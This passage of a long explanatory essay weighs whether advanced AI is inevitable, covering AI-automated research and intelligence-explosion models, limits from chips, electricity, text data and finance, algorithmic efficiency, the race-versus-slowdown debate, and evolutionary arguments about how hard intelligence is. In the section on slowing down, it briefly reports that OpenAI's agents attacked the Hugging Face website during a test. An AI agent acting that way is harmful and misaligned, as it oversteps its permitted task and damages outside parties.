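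Success rates for individual kinds of task differ widely from the average. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models. This limits the total speed-up, because the work that agents can't do still takes as long as before. If agents instantly completed 46% of all research work and people did the rest at their usual speed, research would go only 1.85 times as fast. To reach Cotra's tenfold figure this way, agents would have to do 90% of the work. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind its activity figures for the same reason.

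These figures are hard to compare with METR's estimate for Anthropic because they measure the rate at which tasks are completed, not the rate of progress. OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall faster in 2026, but a backlog of delayed improvements could explain at least part of that. Outside tests may not help much. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that the abilities relevant to AI research are rising fast in public models and getting harder to measure.

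### Compute for experiments

AI systems that produce a hundred times as many research ideas may still have to wait for chips to test them. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tries to measure how well labour can replace compute in AI research. It uses 27 yearly records from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when compute became much cheaper relative to wages. If companies responded by using far more compute per employee, that would suggest that one can replace the other.

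The key number is the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which compute per employee rises when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute. If it is above 1, enough AI labour can make up for a shortage of chips. If it is below 1, the supply of chips caps research effort, however many AI researchers a company runs. The loop could then accelerate only if ideas became easier to find as software improved, which Whitfill and Wu consider implausible.

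Two versions of the calculation gave opposite answers. One measured compute directly and gave an elasticity of 2.58. The other counted how many experiments near the size of the largest models the compute was enough for, and gave −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

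The data are too poor to decide between them. Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company in every year used a third as much compute for research as for training, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's R&D compute that year, which would be nine times as much as the final training runs.

### Friction and diminishing returns

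The AI researcher Nathan Lambert accepts that models will become central to AI development but doubts that they will cause an explosion. *Lossy self-improvement* (Lambert, 2026) identifies three assumptions behind the usual argument for one: models can keep improving themselves, each generation brings larger gains than the last, and the process loses no efficiency. He expects friction to undermine all three, so that progress will look more linear than exponential.

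Lambert's first example of friction is that the research that models can automate is too narrow. An agent can run experiments all day to improve one test score, but the best researchers make many ideas work together and notice when a better score doesn't mean a better model. The objection fits OpenAI's uneven task results, but it is weaker as a prediction because agents have already moved from short coding tasks to research tasks that take people hours or days.

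Cunningham and colleagues describe a related problem. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half of the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduced that process's compute to zero, the total would fall only by half. Progress would speed up for a while and then stall unless AI also learned to improve the other process. Progress also stalls when a method approaches a natural limit. For example, software that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient.

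The loop could also speed up some abilities and not others. Faster algorithms are easy to score, so AI might become superhuman at finding them without becoming much better at work that is hard to check. The feedback would then accelerate progress, but not towards general intelligence. METR's estimate doesn't rule this out, because it covers only well-specified tasks.

The most pessimistic numerical estimate is from the futurist Ramez Naam, who argues in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He reasons, among other things, that companies need exponentially growing resources just to keep up the present pace, and may also need ever better AI. The 9% estimate from Cunningham and colleagues implies that the loop would have to be only about 1.8 times stronger. If the productivity gain is 1.4 to 2 times instead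 of four, their model implies that the loop would have to be about four to seven times stronger, which is close to Naam's range. Naam also wrote that there were no signs of runaway acceleration, but that was in September, before METR published its assessment.

### Methods that pay off only at large scale

Another objection is that estimates of software progress may include gains that come partly from more compute. Some methods barely help small models but help large ones a great deal. Gundlach and colleagues argued in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) that much past progress came from such methods. They estimated that pretraining methods became 2.5 times as efficient each year in the largest models but only 1.5 times as efficient in small ones.

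Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a lack of compute would stop research feedback even if AI kept finding better methods. In this case, capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of the software level and the compute. With compute at 100, raising software from 10 to 100 increases capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising it further to 1,000 has no effect without more compute.

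Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, agrees that the effect makes an explosion less likely but thinks the effect is small. In his invented example, a method improves efficiency by 10% in a run of 10²⁰ operations and fourfold in a run of 10²⁵. If a company discovers the method while its runs are small and measures the benefit after they have grown a thousandfold, it will greatly overestimate how much the discovery alone contributed.

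But Davidson thinks companies measure progress every few months, and compute grows much less in that time. Suppose a company uses 10²⁵ operations to train its best model in 2025 and 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026, and that matching the 2026 model with the 2025 methods would take 10²⁶. The apparent gain in efficiency is 3.3-fold. The company can remove the bias by training a model with the new methods and only the old amount of compute. If matching that smaller model with the old methods takes 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations, the true gain is 2.5-fold.

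This correction is modest, but it lowers the estimated m/b by about a quarter because the ratio depends on the logarithm of the gain. It would leave an estimate of 2 well above the threshold but reduce an estimate of 1.2 to 0.9. Published figures suggest a ratio around 1, so even a small bias could change whether the estimate exceeds the threshold.

### A test of whether the loop sustains itself

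A faster rise in capability isn't enough to establish whether the feedback loop of AI improving AI is strong enough to amplify itself. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) shows mathematically that a company can progress quickly with a weak loop if it has enough people and chips, and that a self-amplifying loop may at first be too slow to notice. A strong loop can also weaken later, as the remaining improvements get harder. Burtsev therefore proposes comparing the strength of the feedback with the rise in difficulty over several generations of models.

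Cunningham and colleagues suggest a randomised trial to measure how much research productivity rises with better models, and a company could extend it to cover difficulty. The extended trial would need two models trained with the same amount of compute, one with last year's methods and one with this year's, so that any difference between them came from software.

1. Some teams use the old model and others the new one to improve the same software, with equal staff and equal compute for experiments. The difference in their rate of progress measures how much the better model helps.
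2. Other teams all use the same model, but some start from last year's software and others from this year's. The difference measures how much harder further improvement has become.

The company would have to measure all improvements at a fixed scale of training to avoid the bias that Davidson describes. If the new model speeds up progress by 30% and the newer software slows it by 20%, the next generation's rate is 1.3 × 0.8 = 1.04 times the last, and the loop sustains itself. If the newer software slows progress by 25% instead, the rate is 1.3 × 0.75 = 0.975 times the last, and progress gradually slows unless the company adds people or chips.

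## Industry data on whether the conditions will keep being met

Even if scaling and feedback are enough to produce general intelligence, somebody has to keep paying for chips, power and data. Whether advanced AI is inevitable in the historical sense depends on how long these supplies can grow, and on whether anyone chooses to stop.

### Chips and electricity

Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI chips have the combined computing power of about 20 million Nvidia H100 chips. One H100 can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. If training uses 40% of that, 100,000 H100s would complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in about a month, and the world's supply could do it in under four hours. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10²⁶ operations, so runs of that size are far from a physical limit. Companies need many more chips than a single run requires because they also run experiments and serve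 customers.

Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, while Anthropic's spending on compute is rising about fourfold a year. One company can outgrow the world supply for a while by taking a larger share of it. OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the total at the end of 2025, and the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. If a developer with a tenth of the total quadrupled its compute every year while the total grew 2.6-fold, it would have half of the world's AI compute in under four years. Soon afterwards, it could grow only as fast as the world supply.

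Electricity may be the tighter limit. Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, and the International Energy Agency (IEA) projects that they will use 1,000 by 2030 under governments' stated policies, with AI facilities causing about three quarters of the increase. The agency's *World Energy Outlook 2026* lists the obstacles as slow grid connections and shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). Planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what the local grids can support, and developers won't build all of them.

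This projection is hard to reconcile with the recent growth in compute. Even if AI facilities had used only 100 terawatt-hours in 2025, adding three quarters of the increase would mean their electricity use grew about 37% a year. For compute to keep growing 2.6-fold a year, the work chips do per unit of electricity would have to nearly double every year. If it doesn't, either the growth in compute will slow before 2030 or the IEA's projection is too low.

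### Text data

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos et al., 2024), written with Epoch AI, gives the best-known estimate of the supply of text. It puts the stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a plausible range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, after allowing for quality and for training on the same text several times. If training sets kept growing at the usual pace, developers would use up this stock between 2026 and 2032.

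The Chinese company Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens in 2025. The stock of text is roughly eight times larger. Under the DeepMind advice to grow model and data together, a model trained on eight times as much text should also be eight times larger, so the stock would be enough for nearly 70 times the compute. A shortage of text would therefore not have stopped pretraining immediately, but it is close enough that developers have started working on replacements.

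One replacement for human-written text is text that models generate, which already made up part of Qwen3's training data. Another is reinforcement learning, which is limited by the supply of tasks that can be scored reliably. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic runs thousands of these practice environments. Both replacements need compute to generate text or attempts, and some outside check on quality. A shortage of text therefore increases the need for chips and better scoring, which developers can buy or build. Nobody has published a comparable estimate of how many useful practice tasks developers could make.

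### Money

Finance could fail much faster than the supply of power or text. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (November 2026) discusses borrowing for AI at length. According to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), the Bank's main figure is that hyperscalers, the companies with the largest data centres, will more than double their AI-related bond issues in 2026 to over $305 billion, or about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings.

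Bonds are only part of the financing. EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026) reports that the total is just over $4 trillion when the Bank adds existing debt, leases, purchase commitments, guarantees and backup facilities. Faisal's *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* (2026) notes that this is not an estimate of losses. The Bank is concerned that the financing has become "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". It is circular when, for example, a chip maker invests in an AI company that spends the money on the chip maker's products, so trouble at one can quickly reduce the other's income.

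A financial crisis would halt new data centres but leave the existing chips running, probably at lower prices. The delay to a given ability would depend on how quickly developers can do more with the compute they have.

### Algorithmic efficiency

Software progress, also called growth in algorithmic efficiency, reduces the training compute needed to reach a given level of performance. Epoch AI notes that the name "algorithmic progress" is slightly misleading, because better data also contribute.

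Estimates of how quickly algorithms become more efficient have risen over time. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance in image recognition halved every 16 months, a gain of about 1.7-fold a year. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) used a figure of threefold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimated about sixfold a year by applying the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index to 179 models and 38 benchmarks. Epoch AI now considers tenfold or more a year possible.

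These figures depend on which model is the starting point. A model that reached its score with mediocre methods and a huge amount of compute is easy to match with much less compute a year later, so including it makes progress look faster than it is among the most efficient developers.

Anthropic's disclosure about its training runs suggests that efficiency matters a great deal in practice. In early 2025 the company said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model and cost a few tens of millions of dollars, but that future models would be much bigger, according to a note on Willison's blog (2025). Most of its 2026 models still used less than 10²⁶ FLOPs, though they were far more capable. McCandlish attributes many of the recent gains to algorithms, as IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports. A reply in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) suggests that the largest models,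 Mythos and Fable, may have used more than 10²⁶.

Kaplan wrote that a developer might stay at the frontier without exceeding 10²⁶ operations in a single training run. He still calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning use so much of it. The figure for the final training run doesn't include compute spent on finding better methods.

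To see what efficiency does to forecasts, suppose that some capability would take 10²⁹ operations with the methods of December 2026, and that a developer can afford 10²⁶. The gap is a factor of 1,000. The budget stays fixed, and each dollar buys 1.3 times as much computation every year, the rate given in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). Hardware and algorithmic gains multiply, so if methods improve by a factor a each year,

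years until affordable = ln(1,000) / ln(1.3 × a)

| Algorithmic gain per year | Years until affordable | Date | Extra delay if the budget halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.3 | 2053 | 32 months |
| 1.5-fold | 10.3 | 2037 | 12 months |
| 3-fold | 5.1 | 2032 | 6 months |
| 6-fold | 3.4 | 2030 | 4 months |
| 10-fold | 2.7 | 2029 | 3 months |

A forecaster who knew the budget and chip prices exactly but ignored algorithmic progress would get the date wrong by more than 20 years. Including algorithmic progress still leaves an eight-year range, because published estimates of its rate differ. The calculation also assumes that the capability is known to need 10²⁹ operations, but no theory gives such a number.

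The last column probably understates the effect of a financial crisis or power shortage. It treats algorithmic progress as independent of the budget, but developing better methods also takes compute. If a developer lost half its compute, the sixfold rate might therefore fall too. If it fell to threefold, the date would move from 2030 to about mid-2032.

### The argument that competition makes scaling unavoidable

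None of these limits looks likely to stop progress outright within the next few years, so the historical claim depends largely on whether companies and governments would deliberately hold back. The argument that they can't is familiar from game theory. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (July 2026) described a growing consensus among AI leaders that a slowdown may be necessary but that no laboratory can risk slowing down alone.

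In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. The first row below gives one company's payoffs in this game. The second row subtracts 2 from those payoffs whenever anyone races, to account for the risk of a disaster that harms everyone.

| | Both slow down | Only the rival slows down | Only this company slows down | Both race |
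|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shared danger | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Shared danger | 3 | 2 | −1 | 0 |

Without a shared danger, racing always scores one point more than slowing down. With a shared danger, a company should slow down if it is confident that its rival will too, and race otherwise. Racing is then no longer inevitable, and the outcome depends on trust and inspection. The numbers are invented, but the company leaders' statements fit the second row better. According to Mowshowitz's summary of *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki wrote that OpenAI would hold back further scaling as needed but could not do it alone.

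The behaviour of OpenAI and Anthropic is the best evidence for the competition argument. *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* (Constantin, 2026) notes that Pachocki called for a slowdown on the same day that OpenAI reported its agents were doing 3.1 days of work for every human workday. Amodei concedes that a company at the front speeds up the whole field. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) adds that Anthropic's strategy of setting an example on safety also leads others to race towards superintelligence.

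Rivalry between countries is harder to manage. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build it first. Efficiency gains also bring in more competitors. If the combined gain is 7.8-fold a year, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost about $210,000 in three years. But newcomers would have to know the new methods, many of which the leading companies keep secret.

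### The argument that it is a choice

Karpf (2026) writes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that "nothing about the AI future is inevitable." He argues that technologies follow money and that laws change where the money is, so the current race results from current rules. He also doubts that the industry should police itself, and notes that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed slowing it.

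Some people who stand to lose a good deal from a slowdown now support one. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei and Pachocki, signed a July statement asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that becomes necessary (Fortune, 2026). Pachocki wrote in September that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (quoted in The AI Downside, *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Calls Its AI ‘An Alien Mind’*, 2026). He later proposed common limits based partly on loss.

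Amodei's plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) has three steps. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with employee-level access, companies in democratic countries would agree on standards and limits, and governments would then seek a wider agreement that includes authoritarian states. In 2023, he thought a pause made little sense because models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had attacked the website Hugging Face during a test in July.

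The companies have also voluntarily held back a little. OpenAI believed slightly more compute would bring another leap in mathematics, but kept that compute for alignment research, according to 新智元's *OpenAI首席科学家：我们已造出异星心智 全人类都要刹车了* (2026). Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. It will also wait 14 days after training each frontier model before using it for research on making future models more capable. Parekh's newsletter post on the plan, *AI* (2026), notes that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days.

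Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the voluntary 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate and imagines that six more generations of models might be enough for a takeoff. Over six generations, the voluntary wait would total at most 12 weeks. The proposed legal wait would total 12 to 18 months, close to the "extra year or two" that Amodei thinks could greatly reduce the risk. Anthropic's pledge therefore shows that a company can slow down at some cost, but not that one will accept a delay as long as Amodei considers useful.

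Older technologies provide some evidence that agreements can hold for longer. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 or 20 countries might have nuclear weapons by 1975, but only nine have them today, after decades of treaties, inspections and pressure from the great powers. The 1987 Montreal Protocol phased profitable ozone-destroying chemicals out of most uses, helped by manufacturers' ability to sell substitutes. Molecular biologists voluntarily halted some gene-splicing experiments in 1974 and resumed them under safety rules the following year. But the Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, which had no inspections, and then ran a huge secret programme. These are selected cases, so they show that restraint is possible but not how often it works.

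Large AI training runs need specialised chips from a few manufacturers, and large data centres, like uranium enrichment plants, are hard to hide, which makes both easier to monitor. But the computation needed for a given AI capability falls sixfold a year, unlike the amount of uranium needed for a bomb. backslashN worries that the 10²⁶ disclosure undermines plans for international agreements that would monitor only the largest clusters. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both set their thresholds at 10²⁶ operations, and McCandlish said that relying on this number had left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules.

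Anthropic has proposed lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ operations. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold each year, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations now would fall below the new threshold in about 15 months. A lasting agreement would therefore have to keep lowering its compute limit, or limit capability and the speed of AI research directly, which would require inspectors inside the companies.

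## What animal evolution shows about how easily intelligence arises

Evolution is the only known process that has produced general intelligence without a designer. It varies organisms at random and keeps those that reproduce, which is a crude form of training with feedback. A species' competitors often improve along with it, as in AlphaZero's games against itself. If an undirected process could produce intelligence this way, people directing the search presumably could too.

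### The argument from evolution

The roboticist Moravec and the philosopher David Chalmers both made versions of this argument. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, set out its premises:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If evolution produced human intelligence, then doing so is not extremely hard for evolutionary processes.
3. If it is not extremely hard for evolution, it is not extremely hard for engineers.
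4. If it is not extremely hard for engineers, they will probably do it before too long.

There are good reasons to think that engineers could produce intelligence if evolution did. Natural selection isn't directed at intelligence, and much of it acts on other traits, such as immune defences and parasites' ways of evading them. A larger brain also uses more energy and takes longer to mature, and in a dangerous environment an animal may die before it benefits from what it learns. Engineers can reward the desired ability directly and gradually make the tests harder. But these advantages don't prove that engineers will find a workable design, and Shulman and Bostrom point out that anyone confident enough in engineers' abilities wouldn't need the argument from evolution.

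The more serious trouble is with the second premise, because evolution might have succeeded on Earth by extraordinary luck.

### What people can infer from their own existence

Intelligence might evolve on 900,000 out of a million planets with simple life, or on only one. In either case, every species that asks how hard it is for intelligence to evolve will find that intelligence evolved on its own planet. Because of this observer selection effect, we seem unable to infer which case is true from the mere fact that humans evolved.

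Philosophers disagree about whether that settles the question. Under the self-sampling assumption, people should reason as if they were randomly selected from all observers of some relevant kind. All intelligent species in both universes make the same observation, so it favours neither universe. Under the self-indication assumption, one's own existence is also evidence for hypotheses with more observers, so it favours the first universe by 900,000 to 1. Even if biologists had evidence favouring the second by 1,000 to 1, the first would still be 900 times as likely.

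The second premise is therefore almost certainly true under the self-indication assumption, but that assumption has consequences that many people find hard to accept. For example, anyone who assigns a nonzero probability to a world with infinitely many observers like themselves must become certain that they live in one.

Whitmire makes another argument against the selection effect in his work on the origin of life, which *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (2026) summarises. He argues that scientists should ask how probable the evidence was before it occurred. The chance that a given planet would produce intelligence was 90% in one of the two universes and one in a million in the other, so by that standard Earth's success is strong evidence for the first. The weakness of this argument is that nobody picked Earth in advance, since people study this planet because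 they evolved on it.

### Birds, mammals and octopuses

Even on the self-sampling assumption, the objection does not apply to some evidence. Humans could not exist unless their own ancestors had evolved intelligence, but they could exist even if crows had not evolved it. Shulman and Bostrom use the example of echolocation, which humans didn't need either. Suppose the chance that echolocation exists on only 1% of planets with observers is equal to the chance that it exists on all of them. Finding it on Earth then makes the second possibility 100 times as likely as the first.

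The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike animal that lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses later evolved large nervous systems, and they solve puzzles and use tools. Crows, whose line separated from the mammals' more than 300 million years ago, make tools. A crow named Betty, without being trained to do so, bent a straight wire into a hook to pull a bucket of food out of a tube.

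Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (2025) recounts a decades-long dispute over whether intelligence evolved separately in birds and mammals. Mammals have a neocortex, an outer sheet of brain tissue with six layers, and anatomists once thought that advanced cognition required it. Birds have clumps of neurons instead. In the 1960s Harvey Karten found that the connections in one of these clumps, the dorsal ventricular ridge, resemble those of the neocortex, and concluded that birds and mammals had inherited the circuit from a common ancestor. Luis Puelles later found that the two structures grow from different parts of the embryo, and concluded that they had evolved separately.

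Three studies published in *Science* in February 2025 combined the two approaches. One of them, *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, by Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues, traced when and where neurons form in chicks, mice and geckos. In all three animals, sensory information passes through a similar chain, in which one group of neurons receives the input, a second combines it and a third sends the result elsewhere. But in the chick's ridge the input neurons form first, whereas in the mouse other neurons form before them. A single type of mouse stem cell can also produce every neuron in the circuit, while the chick needs at least two types. The researchers consider separate evolution the simpler explanation, though they say their method cannot definitively rule out common descent.

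The other two studies show how much the groups still share. *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds*, by Bastienne Zaremba's team, found that birds have most of the same inhibitory neurons as mammals and reptiles, while many of the excitatory ones have diverged. *Enhancer-driven cell type comparison reveals similarities between the mammalian and bird pallium* compared the stretches of DNA that control which genes are active in each type of cell, and found strong similarities in the inhibitory neurons. So similar circuits evolved twice, but from a shared set of components.

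This is decent evidence that getting from a simple nervous system to a crow's abilities is not extremely hard. It is much weaker evidence about the steps before and after. All these animals inherited neurons, which evolved only once as far as Shulman and Bostrom know, and the common ancestor may have had some other obscure but essential feature. Eyes, for example, evolved many times, but always with light-sensitive proteins that the common ancestor already had. Geckos also have versions of the circuit but aren't known for planning, so the circuit can't be sufficient by itself.

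No second species has reached human-level intelligence. An octopus's brain might work in a way that evolution cannot extend to science and engineering, much as a chess program can't be enlarged into a general reasoner. But the lack of a second case isn't strong evidence that such intelligence is hard to evolve, since the first species to reach it may take over the niche and drive its nearest rivals to extinction.

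### Carter's hard steps

In 1983, the physicist Brandon Carter used the timing of human evolution to judge how easily intelligence arises. Intelligence took over four billion years to appear on Earth, close to the whole period for which the planet can support life. Carter saw no reason why the typical time for evolving intelligence should match the lifetime of a star. If it were much shorter, intelligence should have appeared much earlier in Earth's history. He concluded that it is probably far longer, so that most suitable planets never produce intelligence and the few that do are lucky.

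On this account, evolution had to pass through one or more hard steps, each of which would typically take longer than the time available on Earth. The economist Robin Hanson compares this to a burglar who has one hour to pick several locks. If one lock takes ten hours on average and another a million years, nearly every attempt fails. In the rare successes, the two locks take about the same time to open on average, so the times don't show which was harder.

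The number of hard steps is easier to estimate. If n hard steps all happen within some period, the chance that they are all finished in the first fraction f of it is f^n. Earth is about 4.5 billion years old and may stay habitable for another 1.1 billion, so f is about 0.8.

| Hard steps | Successful planets on which intelligence appears at least this early |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
| 3 | 51% |
| 7 | 21% |
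| 20 | 1% |
| 100 | about 1 in 5 billion |

If the model is right, humans therefore can't be the product of hundreds of improbable, or "hard", steps. Carter first proposed one or two, assuming that Earth would remain habitable for as long as the Sun burned steadily. Shorter estimates of the habitable period allow more steps, and *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007) reconsidered the number. The model also makes it very unlikely that more than one hard step occurred in the six million years since the human and chimpanzee lines separated. That is encouraging for engineers, but a single step could still take a million years of trial and error.

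If most planets quickly evolve a poor type of nervous system that then crowds out better ones, intelligence could also be very rare without the timing of evolution showing this on the planets where it does arise.

Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, propose that there may be no hard steps. The usual candidates are the origins of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells, animals and *Homo sapiens*, and the main reason for thinking them improbable is that each seems to have happened only once. But other origins may have died out without a trace, or the first success may have prevented a second. For example, biologists long believed that complex cells had acquired photosynthesis directly from bacteria only once, until they found that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done something similar around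 100 million years ago. Only three such species are known, and if they had lived and died out a billion years earlier, we would not know they had existed.

Mills and colleagues also offer a reason for humans' late arrival, though Carter had found it hard to imagine one. People need at least 53% to 59% of the present level of oxygen, and the atmosphere reached that level reliably only about 400 million years ago, after 91% of Earth's history had passed. They don't claim that they have refuted Carter or that *Homo sapiens* was inevitable.

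Their point greatly changes the calculation. If the period suitable for human-like animals began 400 million years ago and has a billion years left, humans appeared 29% of the way through it. If that period contained one hard step, it would be finished that early 29% of the time. Two hard steps would both be finished that early 8% of the time, and three 2% of the time. This mostly removes the coincidence that Carter set out to explain, though one very hard step remains possible. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026) likewise treats humanity's late arrival as only weak evidence that life is slow to develop intelligence.

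### The human brain as a scaled-up primate brain

If there was a hard step after the apes, it should have left some mark on the brain. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel looked for one by counting cells. Her group dissolves brain tissue into a uniform suspension of cell nuclei, then counts a small sample to work out the total. Her group's *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* reports that the human brain has the mass expected of a primate with that many neurons, and the expected proportion of them in the cerebral cortex. The total number of neurons does stand out, at about three times that of a gorilla or an orangutan, according to *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity*.

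Neuron counts also help to explain why animals with bigger brains aren't cleverer than people. In *The elephant brain in numbers*, Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014) counted 257 billion neurons in an African elephant's brain, but 97.5% of them were in the cerebellum, which helps to control movement. According to *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*, the human cortex has 12 to 16 billion neurons, compared with 6 to 11 billion in elephants and whales.

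This looks like biological evidence for the scaling hypothesis, but the neuron counts are less certain than their fame suggests. The usual figure of 86 billion neurons in a human brain is the average of four men's brains. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, calculates that four brains can only place the average between 73 and 99 billion, and that the one other study, of five elderly women, gives 61 to 73 billion. Nobody has explained the difference. Even with an error of that size, humans would still have more neurons than any other ape.

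It is less certain that neuron count is what matters. *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues* finds the evidence ambiguous even among primates. Guppies bred for larger brains did better on cognitive tests, but a study of laboratory mice found no link between neuron number and performance. Brains may also differ in layout. The prefrontal cortex, which is important for planning, makes up nearly 30% of the human neocortex and 17% of the chimpanzee's, according to *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers*.

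The larger objection concerns language and culture. People with brains like ours lived for tens of thousands of years without writing or science, so brain size alone can't explain what people can do now. *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026) examines symbolic language as a possible bottleneck comparable to the genetic code. If language required a rare innovation in the brain, scaling up an ape's brain would not have been enough to produce human intelligence. If language came with a larger brain and a longer childhood, the scaling view still holds, but it must also account for how much of human intelligence is learned from other people. Language models have the advantage of learning from people from the start, since they train on human writing.

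Neuron numbers, childhood, diet, tool use and social life all changed in the human lineage. Because there is only one such lineage to examine, we cannot tell from evolution how much each change contributed to intelligence.

### From biology to training compute

Some forecasters have tried to use evolution or the brain to estimate how much compute a machine would need. Shulman and Bostrom considered what it would take to rerun evolution on a computer:

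1. About 10¹⁹ insects are alive at any time. With 100,000 neurons each, they have 10²⁴ neurons, and other animals might raise the total to 10²⁵.
2. Nervous systems have existed for less than a billion years, or about 3 × 10¹⁶ seconds.
3. Simulating a neuron for one second takes about 1,000 operations in a simple model. More abstract models might need only one, and very detailed ones about ten billion.

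Multiplying these gives between 3 × 10⁴¹ and 3 × 10⁵¹ operations. (Shulman and Bostrom give the speed needed to finish in a year as 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ operations per second, though their inputs seem to imply 10³⁴ at the low end.) In a 2020 draft report on AI timelines, Ajeya Cotra used a similar calculation for the "evolution anchor" and arrived at about 10⁴¹ operations. All the world's AI chips would need about 160 billion years to perform that many.

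Most of the uncertainty is about how much of this work an engineer could skip. Shulman and Bostrom say that the saving could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude for all anyone knows. If it is 5, the work falls from 10⁴¹ operations to 10³⁶, which is still ten billion times as much as a training run of 10²⁶ operations. With a saving of 25, one H100 chip could do the work in ten seconds. Large savings are plausible because backpropagation calculates a useful change for every parameter at once, while evolution relies on helpful mutations arising by chance. But the 10⁴¹ total could also be too low. If only one planet in a million evolves intelligence, a reliable rerun would need a million Earths, or 10⁴⁷ operations. Simulating a realistic environment for the animals would add more.

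Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience, proposed in 2022 leaving evolution out and counting only the computation a brain does in one lifetime. In his model, the capability of a well-designed system, whether a brain or a machine, depends on its total training compute, which is the number of operations per cycle multiplied by the number of cycles.

| System | Lifetime or training compute (operations) |
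|---|---|
| Honey bee | 10¹⁷ |
| Lizard | 10¹⁹ |
| Cat | 2 × 10²¹ |
| Raven | 2 × 10²² |
| GPT-3 | 3 × 10²³ |
| Human | 10²⁵ |

The order is roughly as expected, and on this basis Cannell predicted that machines would become as capable as people between 2026 and 2032. The fit is less impressive than it looks, because he chose the examples and there is no agreed way to rank a raven against a program that writes text. His full table also includes the computers that secured the Ethereum cryptocurrency, which did 5 × 10²⁸ operations and learned nothing. The model excludes such cases by requiring an efficient learning system, but how to build one is a large part of what a forecaster needs to know. The long-finned pilot whale is also hard to explain, since it may have more than twice as many cortical neurons as a person. To explain this, Cannell suggests that the whale matures faster and has less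 to learn from in the open ocean.

The human figure of 10²⁵ operations is uncertain. Over 30 years, or about 10⁹ seconds, it works out to 10¹⁶ operations per second. Moravec estimated 10¹⁴ per second for the brain, which would lower the lifetime total to 10²³, less than it took to train GPT-3.

Cotra's evolution anchor and Cannell's lifetime figure differ by a factor of 10¹⁶ because the lifetime figure takes the newborn brain's design as given, while the evolution anchor counts the computation done by every animal that lived while selection was producing that design. Amodei's comparison puts pretraining somewhere between the two, but nobody has found a way to measure where.

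## The record of forecasts and what experts say they understand

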